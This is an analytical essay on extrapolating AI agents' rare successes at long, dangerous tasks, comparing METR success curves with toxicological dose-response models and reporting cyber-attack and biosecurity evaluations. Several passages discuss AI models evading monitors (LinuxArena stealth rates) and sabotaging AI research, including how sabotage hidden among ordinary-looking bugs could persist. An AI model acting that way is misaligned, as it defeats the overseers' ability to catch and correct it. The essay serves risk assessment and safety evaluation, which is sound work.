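# Estimating rare successes at dangerous tasks from AI performance curves

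## Success curves and dose-response curves

An AI agent works through a task on its own, running commands and reading the results until it submits an answer. Evaluators often describe an agent's capability by its *success curve*, the probability that it completes a task as a function of the time a skilled human needs for that task. The curve falls as tasks get longer. Evaluators usually publish the *50% horizon*, the human task time at which the agent succeeds half the time. For some safety questions, lower success rates matter more, because an agent that completes a sufficiently hazardous task one time in a hundred may already be a concern. Hazardous tasks also tend to be long, which puts them in the *low tail* of the curve, where success is rare and tests are few.

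Toxicologists have faced a similar problem for decades. They give animals high doses of a chemical because low doses produce almost no effects in a group of affordable size, and then infer the small risks to people at low doses from the results. Their usual curve has the same formula as the usual curve for AI agents, so much of what they have learned, and much of what they still argue about, also applies to AI agents.

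### How METR builds a success curve

The best-known success curves come from METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, chosen to vary widely in how long they take a person. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster. A program scores the result of each task.

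METR then pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. They work from the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so one very slow person does not raise it much. These people are new to each task, which slows them down. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs to METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a skilled newcomer two hours, but it might take someone who knows the project a few minutes.

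Next the agent attempts every task several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR later made six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the passing score at roughly human performance. Each task then becomes one data point, with a human time and a fraction of runs passed.

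Through this cloud METR draws a logistic curve in the logarithm of task time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human task time and p(t) the probability of success. The fit supplies two numbers for each agent. One is h, the 50% horizon: put t = h into the formula and p is one half. The other is the *slope* β, which controls how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. The formula is easier to take in as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success are simply (h/t)^β. With β = 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. (Logarithms to base 2 are common in this literature, and a slope on that scale is 0.69 times the β used here.)

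The curve is an average over tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines an agent's success curve at time t as its expected success on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and the curve doesn't show these differences.

Solving the formula for t gives the task time at which success has fallen to any chosen probability p, the *p-horizon*:

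t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a plausible slope. With p = 0.8, the formula gives a ratio of 4^(1/β), so a ratio of 5 means a slope of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours has a 1/(1 + 4^0.86), or about 23%, chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 1% horizon is 2 × 99^(1/0.86), or about 415 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, so if the curve holds, this agent should complete one in a hundred tasks that take a person two and a half months.

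The other ratios in their range give quite different answers at that end of the curve:

| Success rate | 80% horizon 4 times shorter (β = 1.00) | 5 times shorter (β = 0.86) | 6 times shorter (β = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 18 hours | 26 hours | 34 hours |
| 1% | 198 hours | 415 hours | 759 hours |

A ten-minute difference between estimates of the 80% horizon becomes a difference of more than three working months at the 1% horizon, even when both estimates assume a logistic curve. Other curves fit the same kind of data about as well.

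### Where the measurements stand

METR published its latest evaluations of public agents in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, though agents remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. Kwa and colleagues had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the leading agents' horizon was roughly one hour in early 2025. The update adds tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended.

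METR needed the new tasks because agents could already do nearly all of the old ones. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Only 31 of the tasks were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on just 5 of those, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the point estimate literally. By May, METR's results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it had at the time.

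Long tasks are scarce mainly because timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Data on the low tail are even scarcer than these figures suggest. If an agent's average success rate on the 31 long tasks were 1%, six runs at each task, or 186 runs in total, would yield only about two passes. For the strongest agents, tasks of about 8 hours are no longer in the low tail. An agent with a 12-hour horizon, like Claude Opus 4.6, and the slope from the example above would have a 1% horizon of about 2,500 hours, or fifteen months of full-time work. Timing a group of contractors on a task that long is impractical.

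For some older agents, the 1% horizon is within the range of METR's tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the 50% horizon of the early versions of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, and with the same slope their 1% horizon would be around 12 hours. So there is some data on low tails, though it comes from agents that are no longer a concern. It applies to new agents only if their curves have the same shape, and Nguyen and Fithian give some reason to think they do. They compared METR's usual fit, where every agent has its own slope, with one where all agents share a single slope and differ only in h. On data held back from the fitting, the shared slope did better on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy. Those measures average over the whole curve, however, so a poor fit in the tail could easily go undetected. If the slope is shared, every p-horizon is a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon, so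 the 1% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon does.

### Why the headline is the 50% point

The middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate, because the curve is steep there and nearly flat in the tail. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a 51% horizon of about 115 minutes, so an error of one percentage point in the measured success rate changes the answer by about 5%. In the tail, the 1% horizon is 415 hours and the 2% horizon is 183 hours, so the same error changes the answer by more than half.

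Kwa and colleagues write that measuring an agent's horizon at a given success rate requires many tasks of about that length which the agent completes at about that rate. They don't report horizons at 95% or above because this would take very large sets of tasks with almost no scoring errors. METR similarly explains on its results page that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. If a bug makes 2 tasks in 100 impossible, no agent can score above 98%, so its 99% horizon does not exist.

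Their discussion of extreme success rates covers very high ones, because their readers mostly want to know when an agent becomes dependable. The same requirement applies to very low rates. Measuring a 1% horizon takes many long tasks that the agent nearly always fails, and a scoring error that turned one in a hundred failures into a pass would about double the measured rate.

Even the estimate of the 50% point has become less stable as the suite's tasks have become too easy for agents. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

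### A dose-response experiment

In a *quantal* dose-response experiment, each animal either responds or does not. The toxicologist divides the animals into groups, gives every animal in a group the same dose, and counts how many in each group die, develop a tumour, or show whatever response is under study. The fraction that responds usually rises in an S shape when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. A fitted curve gives the *median effective dose*, the dose at which half the animals respond (called the median lethal dose if the response is death).

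In 1935 the biologist Chester Bliss analysed a small data set that statisticians still use in teaching. Eight groups of about 60 flour beetles each spent five hours in air containing carbon disulphide, a poisonous gas, at concentrations from 49 to 77 milligrams per litre. At the weakest concentration 6 of 59 beetles died, at 61 milligrams 28 of 56 died, and at the strongest all 60 died. A logistic curve fitted to the eight fractions gives a median lethal dose of about 59 milligrams per litre.

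The same curve reaches 1% at about 43 milligrams, a lower concentration than any in the experiment. Adding a group at that concentration would not have helped much. If each of 60 beetles has a 1% chance of dying, more often than not all 60 survive, and the toxicologist cannot tell a 1% risk from no risk. So the estimate for low doses has to come from the shape of the curve at higher doses.

### Reading a long task as a low dose

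To bring the two kinds of experiment together, treat the dose as one divided by the task time. A long task is then a low dose. Write d for 1/t and D for 1/h, and the success curve becomes

p = 1 / (1 + (D/d)^β)

which is the logistic dose-response curve exactly, with D as the median effective dose. Nothing has changed except the direction of the horizontal axis.

| Toxicology | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
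| Dose | 1 / human task time |
| An animal responds | A run succeeds |
| Median effective dose | 1 / the 50% horizon |
| Low dose, rare response | Long task, rare success |

In the low tail, where t is much larger than h, the probability of success is very nearly (h/t)^β, or (d/D)^β in terms of dose. With β = 1, halving the dose halves the risk, and doubling the task's length halves the probability of success.

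The slopes are very different. For Bliss's beetles, β is about 15, and a 36% increase in concentration raises the death rate from 1% to 50%. For the agent in the example, β is 0.86, and going from 1% to 50% success takes a change in task time of a factor of about 200. Beetles from one laboratory stock all die at similar concentrations, but tasks of equal length vary far more in how hard they are for an agent, which spreads the curve out. The low tail for AI is therefore long and shallow, and extrapolating along it spans a much wider range of task times.

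The algebra is exact, but its input is less certain. A toxicologist can weigh a dose, whereas human time is only a stand-in for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' own results and compared it with human time. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

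The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task time were off by the same factor, the 1% horizon would move by that factor too. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem because they change the slope, and there is reason to expect some. Kwa and colleagues average only the successful human attempts, and they think this makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people fail those more than half the time. If so, the true curve is flatter than the fitted one and the 1% horizon is longer than estimated.

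An evaluator also cannot change only the length of a task, as a toxicologist can change only the concentration of a solution. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or mistakes that cannot be undone. Longer tasks tended to be messier, and each extra point on the 16-point scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone would predict.

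An evaluator has the advantage of being able to run the same agent on the same task a thousand times, each from a fresh start. A beetle dies only once, so nobody can find out how often that particular beetle would have survived the same dose.

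## When an occasional success is enough to matter

An attacker can run the same agent on the same task a thousand times, so a success rate far too low for an ordinary customer may be high enough to do harm. A *safety threshold* is a capability level at which a developer or regulator requires action, such as stronger safeguards before release. To set one, the developer or regulator needs to know the chance that somebody using the agent will succeed at least once in all the attempts they can make.

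### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. It takes 69 attempts to reach an even chance and 299 to reach 95%.

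The formula also works backwards. If P is the highest overall chance of success that a regulator will tolerate, the success rate per attempt has to stay below 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The table sets P at one half and takes the agent from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.86:

| Attempts available | Success rate per attempt that gives an even chance overall | Task length at which the agent has that rate |
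|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 hours |
| 10 | 6.7% | 43 hours |
| 100 | 0.69% | about 650 hours |

If a dangerous task allows only one attempt, an AI has an even chance of success when the task is as long as its 50% horizon. With a hundred attempts, it has an even chance of succeeding at least once on a task more than three hundred times as long.

The last column assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard. This overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because an agent that cannot do a particular task gains nothing by trying it again. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI results that show the size of this effect. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt. The formula would predict 96% within four attempts, but the model solved 68.7%.

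So the right p depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who will take any victim can move to a new target after each failure, and p is the agent's average success rate across targets. An attacker who wants to get into one particular system faces the same task every time, and p is the agent's success rate at that task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability document for Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a test that resembles the first case. The AI searched for flaws in open-source software from roughly 830 starting points and earned the top grade, for taking control of what the program does next, on 17 of them. That is an average of 2%, but an attacker who does not care which program is vulnerable has 17 to choose from.

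### When retries are free

The formula describes a real hazard only if attempts require few resources, the attacker can recognise a success, and a failure neither ends the project nor alerts anyone who could stop it.

Attempts are often cheap. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a cost of about £65 for one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a long simulated attack on a company network. A hundred attempts would cost about £6,500. Defenders also use repeated attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) set up its security agent CodeMender to call a small, inexpensive AI up to five times for each report, and the combination performed competitively with much larger AIs on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

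Recognising a success is easy in some fields and very hard in others. Someone attacking a piece of software can find out in seconds, on their own computer, whether the attack works. There is no such check for a biological weapon plan. When experts probed Mythos 5.1 for help of this kind, Anthropic found order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses, and the users who caught them were mostly those who knew how to challenge the AI's advice. If one plan in a hundred is sound and a novice can't tell which, generating a hundred plans leaves the novice with a 1% chance of picking the right one. They could test the plans in a laboratory, but then n is the number of experiments they can run, however many plans the AI generates.

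The remaining condition, that failure has no consequences, is easy to put into the algebra. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d and shut the attacker out when they do. An attacker who keeps going until one side wins will succeed with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p = 1% and defenders never notice a failure, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If defenders notice one failure in a hundred, the attacker's chance of success is about 50%. If they notice one in ten, it is 9%, and if they notice every failure, it is 1%, the same as for a single try.

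Covert action by an AI under close monitoring is closer to the single-try case. On LinuxArena, which tests whether an AI can carry out hidden actions without a monitor noticing, Anthropic reports a stealth success rate of 22% for Mythos 5.1 in one setting and 13.9% in another. If the developer withdraws the AI the first time the monitor catches it, those rates are the relevant ones. Even at the higher rate, a plan needing five undetected actions in a row would then work about one time in two thousand.

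### A simulated attack that sometimes succeeds

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing whole attacks, provide an example of a modest success rate on a long, hazardous task. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

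In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first AI to complete the 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that an AI reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Any measured success probability p therefore applies only to the token budget allowed per attempt.

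AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder, and in 3 according to AISI's later post.

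Every attempt here is at the same network from a fresh start, so differences between tasks don't make the formula inaccurate. At a success rate of 30%, two attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even at 7%, ten attempts would give a roughly even chance of at least one success. Airbus Protect (2026), a security consultancy, calls a 70% failure rate catastrophic in a defensive context, but it is only a nuisance to an attacker who can keep trying.

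However, the ranges had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The test measures p with d fixed at zero. If real defenders caught half of all failed attempts, an attacker with a 30% per-attempt success rate would eventually get in 46% of the time rather than nearly always, and good defences would presumably lower the 30% as well.

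Low success rates on long tasks also matter because they can rise quickly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the 32 steps are equally hard and independent. An agent that gets each step right 87% of the time then completes the attack 1% of the time. At 96.3% per step it completes the attack 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. A developer who waits for reliable success before acting may have little time between the first warning and the event. On AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, the strongest agents are already past the stage of rare success. Mythos Preview succeeded on every run of all six tasks estimated to take a human eight hours or more.

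### Expected harm

A rough way to combine these considerations is to multiply:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × harm per success

The first two factors give the expected number of successes, which suits harms that add up, such as extorting many separate companies. If the first success does nearly all the damage, as the release of a pandemic pathogen might, the probability of at least one success is the better measure. The two are nearly equal when even one success is unlikely. They differ greatly for a thousand attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, because the expected number of successes is ten while the probability of at least one cannot exceed 100%.

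Only the harm that the AI adds should count, since some attackers would succeed without it. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes stating thresholds as absolute risk above that baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe because of AI. If there were a hundred serious attempts, staying under that limit would mean that AI added less than one in a million to each attempt's chance of success. No feasible number of test runs could measure such a small increase directly, and it applies to the whole attack, including the steps the attacker has to carry out without the AI.

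The obvious objection is that nobody knows any of the three factors well. Google DeepMind largely concedes this in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Several of the company's thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse highly uncertain because historical data is lacking, and it uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. It does not attempt a numerical estimate of the risks of automating AI research. If each factor could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be a thousand times too high or too low, or about fifty times if the errors are independent.

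That uncertainty is too large to derive a threshold from the product alone, but the product is still useful for comparisons. Halving the price of an attempt may double the number of attempts, which would raise expected harm as much as doubling the success rate, but no capability test would detect the change. Harm per success can also differ by many orders of magnitude between hazards, so a single success rate, such as 50%, is unlikely to be the right threshold for all of them.

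### How developers score dangerous tasks

The thresholds mostly don't specify success rates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities an AI needs to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes two alternative conditions for the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, neither of which specifies how often the AI has to succeed. The AI must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

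Success rates come in through the tests that developers use as evidence, and developers score these in quite different ways:

| Developer | Test | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hard cybersecurity challenges | Any success in 10 to 200 attempts |
| Google DeepMind | Most AI research tasks | Best score in 16 two-hour attempts |
| Anthropic | Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser | Share of 250 runs that succeed |
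| Anthropic | Long virology tasks | End-to-end score above 0.80 |
| Anthropic | Evading the screening of DNA orders | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens |
| OpenAI | Hardened browser and operating system | Working attacks in expert-led assessments |

Google DeepMind's rule for cybersecurity challenges comes closest to an attacker's point of view. It is a form of *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. This probability depends heavily on k. An agent with a 1% success rate at a challenge has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and an 87% chance in 200. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges under this rule, which set off the company's early warning. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level.

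The choice of rule hardly matters for Anthropic's Firefox test, which uses the single-run rate, because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 runs. It matters more for the DNA test, because even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern requires success with all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one, which is all an attacker would need. Anthropic plans to retire this test because a passing design may not work biologically. It based its conclusion on a broader judgment rather than this result, and it applies the safeguards for its first chemical and biological threshold anyway.

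OpenAI's evidence for the Critical level included both benchmark scores and demonstrations. In expert-led assessments, its AI Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. A demonstration proves that success is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an outside security company, reported average success rates and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because the targets and tests differed and a capability that appears occasionally will show up in some tests and not in others.

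Anthropic's 2024 document for Claude 3 set a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly an AI's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The AI would cross the threshold by passing at least half of a set of tasks, and it needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task. IAPS objected that such a threshold is difficult to translate into risk to society. A later Anthropic report, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, instead used an average success rate of 50% over five tasks. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether the underlying threshold applied to the listed tasks or to a whole class of tasks taking two to eight hours.

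The tasks changed between the two versions, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable, but the change of rule alone was large. An agent that passed half the tasks one time in ten, and never passed the others, would have crossed the first threshold with an average success rate of 5%, while the second threshold requires 50%.

An agent's score on METR's long tasks can depend heavily on whether occasional successes count. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time, but only 4 (21%) reliably. It may also be able to solve some of the other five. METR usually runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% success rate at a task will fail all six runs more than half the time.

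### The case for reliability

Some evaluators think a capability becomes dangerous when it becomes reliable. Irregular thinks GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk because it can find and exploit serious flaws *consistently*. Google DeepMind's experts used the same reasoning when they agreed with outside testers that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research. The testers found it better at sabotage than its predecessors but inconsistent at complex, multi-step sabotage, and the experts noted that it could not yet carry out such sabotage reliably without help.

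There is a good argument that dependable success at medium-length tasks matters more than rare success at very long ones. Large projects consist of many stages, and unreliability compounds. An agent that gets each of ten stages right half the time completes the whole project about once in a thousand tries. Cotra makes the related point that if long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, but thinks it might go surprisingly far.

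But if the agent, or the person using it, can check each stage before going on, allowing up to seven tries per stage raises the chance of finishing the ten-stage example from 0.1% to 92%. This takes only about twenty stage-length runs on average. So an agent's unreliability is much less of an obstacle to an expert who can spot errors along the way than to a novice who cannot, and much less in software than in biology.

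The argument that unreliable sabotage poses little danger also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. A developer may run an AI on a very large number of internal tasks, each of which is an opportunity for sabotage. A low success rate protects the developer if staff investigate every failed attempt and act on what they find, but if most failures look like ordinary bugs, the AI can keep trying with almost no consequences.

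## Curves that agree at the median and differ in the tail

Because very long tasks are scarce, evaluators usually estimate a 1% horizon by fitting a curve to shorter tasks and extending it. All the estimates so far have used a logistic curve, but several other curves fit the same data about equally well. These curves mostly give similar 50% horizons, but their 1% horizons can differ by a factor of ten or more.

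### Four curves

The logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. The *probit* curve also has two and looks almost the same in the middle:

p = Φ(−s × ln(t/h))

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. The number s sets the steepness. Toxicologists derive this curve by assuming that each animal has a *tolerance*, the largest dose it can take without responding. If the logarithms of the tolerances follow a bell curve, the fraction of animals that respond follows a probit curve. The equivalent assumption for AI is that the difficulties of tasks of the same length follow a bell curve and the agent completes every task below a certain difficulty. The National Academies' *Problems of Risk Estimation*, a 1980 review of methods for judging contaminants in drinking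 water, traces the logistic curve to the chemistry of certain reactions. It finds no theoretical reason to prefer either curve as a description of tolerances.

The other two curves come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Here the agent works its way through the task and may fail at any point. Its *hazard rate* is the chance that it fails in the next minute of the task, given that it has not failed yet, with minutes measured in human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially:

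p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon then completes 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The only adjustable number is h.

The *Weibull* survival curve lets the hazard rate change during the task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When the shape k is 1, this is the exponential curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate declines as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

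### One agent under each curve

Take the agent from the earlier examples, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, one fifth as long. Three of the curves can match both points:

- For the logistic curve, β = 0.86, as before.
- For the probit curve, Φ(0.842) = 0.8, so s = 0.842 / ln 5 = 0.52.
- For the Weibull curve, 2^(−(1/5)^k) must equal 0.8. So (1/5)^k = 0.322, and k = 0.70.

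The exponential curve can match only the 50% horizon, which then fixes its 80% horizon at 39 minutes.

Solving each formula for p = 1% gives the 1% horizon as a multiple of the 50% horizon. The multiple is 99^(1/β), or about 207, for the logistic curve. For the probit curve it is e^(2.326/s), or about 86, because Φ(−2.326) = 1%. Under the exponential curve the agent reaches 1% after 6.6 halvings, so the multiple is 6.6, and for the Weibull curve it is 6.6^(1/k), or about 15. In hours, the four curves look like this:

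| Success rate | Logistic | Probit | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 26 hours | 23 hours | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| 1% | 415 hours | 171 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 6,070 hours | 737 hours | 52 hours | 20 hours |

The agent's 1% horizon is two and a half months of full-time work under the logistic curve and less than one working week under the Weibull curve.

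The gap is just as large at a fixed task length. On a 60-hour task, 30 times the 50% horizon, the chance of success is about 5.1% under the logistic curve, 3.8% under the probit, 0.05% under the Weibull and one in a billion under the exponential. An attacker who tried a hundred different targets of that length could expect about five successes under the logistic curve, but would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one under the Weibull.

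Data from shorter tasks would barely separate the three curves that match both points. On a 54-minute task, their success rates are all between 66% and 68%. On an eight-hour task, the logistic and probit curves both give 23% and the Weibull gives 16%. Detecting that seven-point difference would take a couple of hundred unrelated tasks, but METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in January 2026.

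### What happens at very low doses

The split is easiest to explain using the dose d = 1/t from the comparison with toxicology. A long task is a low dose, and D = 1/h is the median effective dose.

In the low tail of the logistic curve, success is close to (d/D)^β, a power of the dose, so each halving of the dose multiplies the success rate by the same factor, 0.55 in the example. The probit curve is Φ(s × ln(d/D)). Its tail falls faster than any power of the dose, so each halving removes a larger share of the remaining successes than the one before. The Weibull curve is 2^(−(D/d)^k). Because the dose is in the denominator of the exponent, success falls to nearly zero within a narrow range of doses.

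The next table starts each curve at its own 1% horizon:

| Curve | Success rate after doubling the task length | Increase in task length that takes success from 1% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.55% | about 45,000 times |
| Probit | 0.36% | about 100 times |
| Weibull | 0.055% | about 5 times |
| Exponential | 0.01% | 3 times |

Readers who consult the toxicological literature will also meet a "Weibull" curve there, but it is a different function. Leaving aside animals that would have responded without any dose, the formula in the food-additive assessment *Safety of benzophenone to be used as flavouring* is

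p = 1 − exp(−(d/b)^c)

where b and c are the fitted numbers. Both versions use the Weibull distribution, but they apply it to opposite outcomes. An agent succeeds by surviving the task, whereas an animal responds when it fails to survive the dose. At low doses the toxicological version is close to (d/b)^c, a power of the dose, so its tail resembles the logistic curve's.

Confusing the two Weibull versions could cause a large error. If the toxicological version passes through the same 50% and 80% horizons, c is 0.52 and the 1% horizon is about 3,260 times the 50% horizon. For the two-hour agent, this puts the 1% horizon at more than three years of full-time work, compared with 29 hours under the survival version.

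### The same problem in toxicology

By about 1980 toxicologists were fitting several curves to the same animal data. Kovar and Krewski (1981), in *Statistical Procedures for Low Dose Extrapolation of Quantal Response Toxicity Data*, explained how to fit the probit, the logistic, the toxicological Weibull and a "multi-hit" curve, in which a response requires several hits on a target in the body.

The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983) illustrates the result with five curves for one experiment, in which mice received the carcinogen benzopyrene. The curves diverge below the tested doses, and the report says that goodness of fit cannot show which is right. Even the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often cared about much smaller risks, such as 1 in 100,000. The report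 concludes that extrapolation must draw on biological plausibility as well as fit. Most experts would rule out one of the five curves as biologically implausible because it gives an unusually high risk at low doses.

The 1980 review fitted a probit and a logistic curve to the same measurements of thymus shrinkage in rats exposed to dioxin, then used each curve to estimate the effect at a proposed acceptable daily intake. In male rats, the estimated loss of thymus weight was 0.0004% under the probit and 0.02% under the logistic, a fifty-fold difference. In female rats, the estimates were 0.19% and 0.87%, less than a five-fold difference. The estimated effect was much larger in females, so the extrapolation did not go as far into the tail. These curves estimate a change in weight rather than a probability, but they behave in the same way.

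The gap can be much wider for a one-in-a-million risk. The benzophenone assessment reports several fits to one set of animal data and the dose at which each reaches a benchmark level of added response. If the benchmark is 10%, the usual choice for yes-or-no responses, the fitted numbers also determine the dose for a one-in-a-million added risk. The AIC values in the table measure fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower is better, and a difference of one point means very little.

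| Curve | AIC | Dose for 10% added risk | Dose for one-in-a-million added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 201.80 | 7.7 | 0.16 |
| Logistic | 201.84 | 7.0 | 0.0025 |
| Weibull (toxicological) | 202.80 | 5.1 | 0.00005 |

The doses differ by a factor of 1.5 for a 10% risk and by a factor of more than 3,000 for a one-in-a-million risk.

Since the data could not settle which curve to use, toxicologists considered other reasons. According to the National Academies' *Risk Assessment* (1986), the 1980 committee preferred a multistage curve, which treats cancer as the end of a series of changes in a cell, because it had more biological meaning than the probit or logistic. The curve also tended to give higher risks at low doses, so any error would probably overstate the risk. Freedman and Zeisel (1988), in *From Mouse-to-Man*, saw no sound way to choose a curve on either biological or statistical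 grounds, and little hope of progress until scientists understood cancer better.

Another proposal, made by Mantel and Bryan in 1961, kept the probit curve but lowered its slope. They argued that real populations usually have more extreme members than a bell curve allows, so the fitted slope is too steep for low doses. The common version of their method, as the National Academies describe it, uses a slope of one standard deviation for every tenfold change in dose. The probit curve in the worked example has a slope of 1.2 on that scale. Lowering it to 1, with the 50% horizon held fixed, moves the 1% horizon from 86 to 212 times the 50% horizon, almost exactly as far as switching to the logistic curve would.

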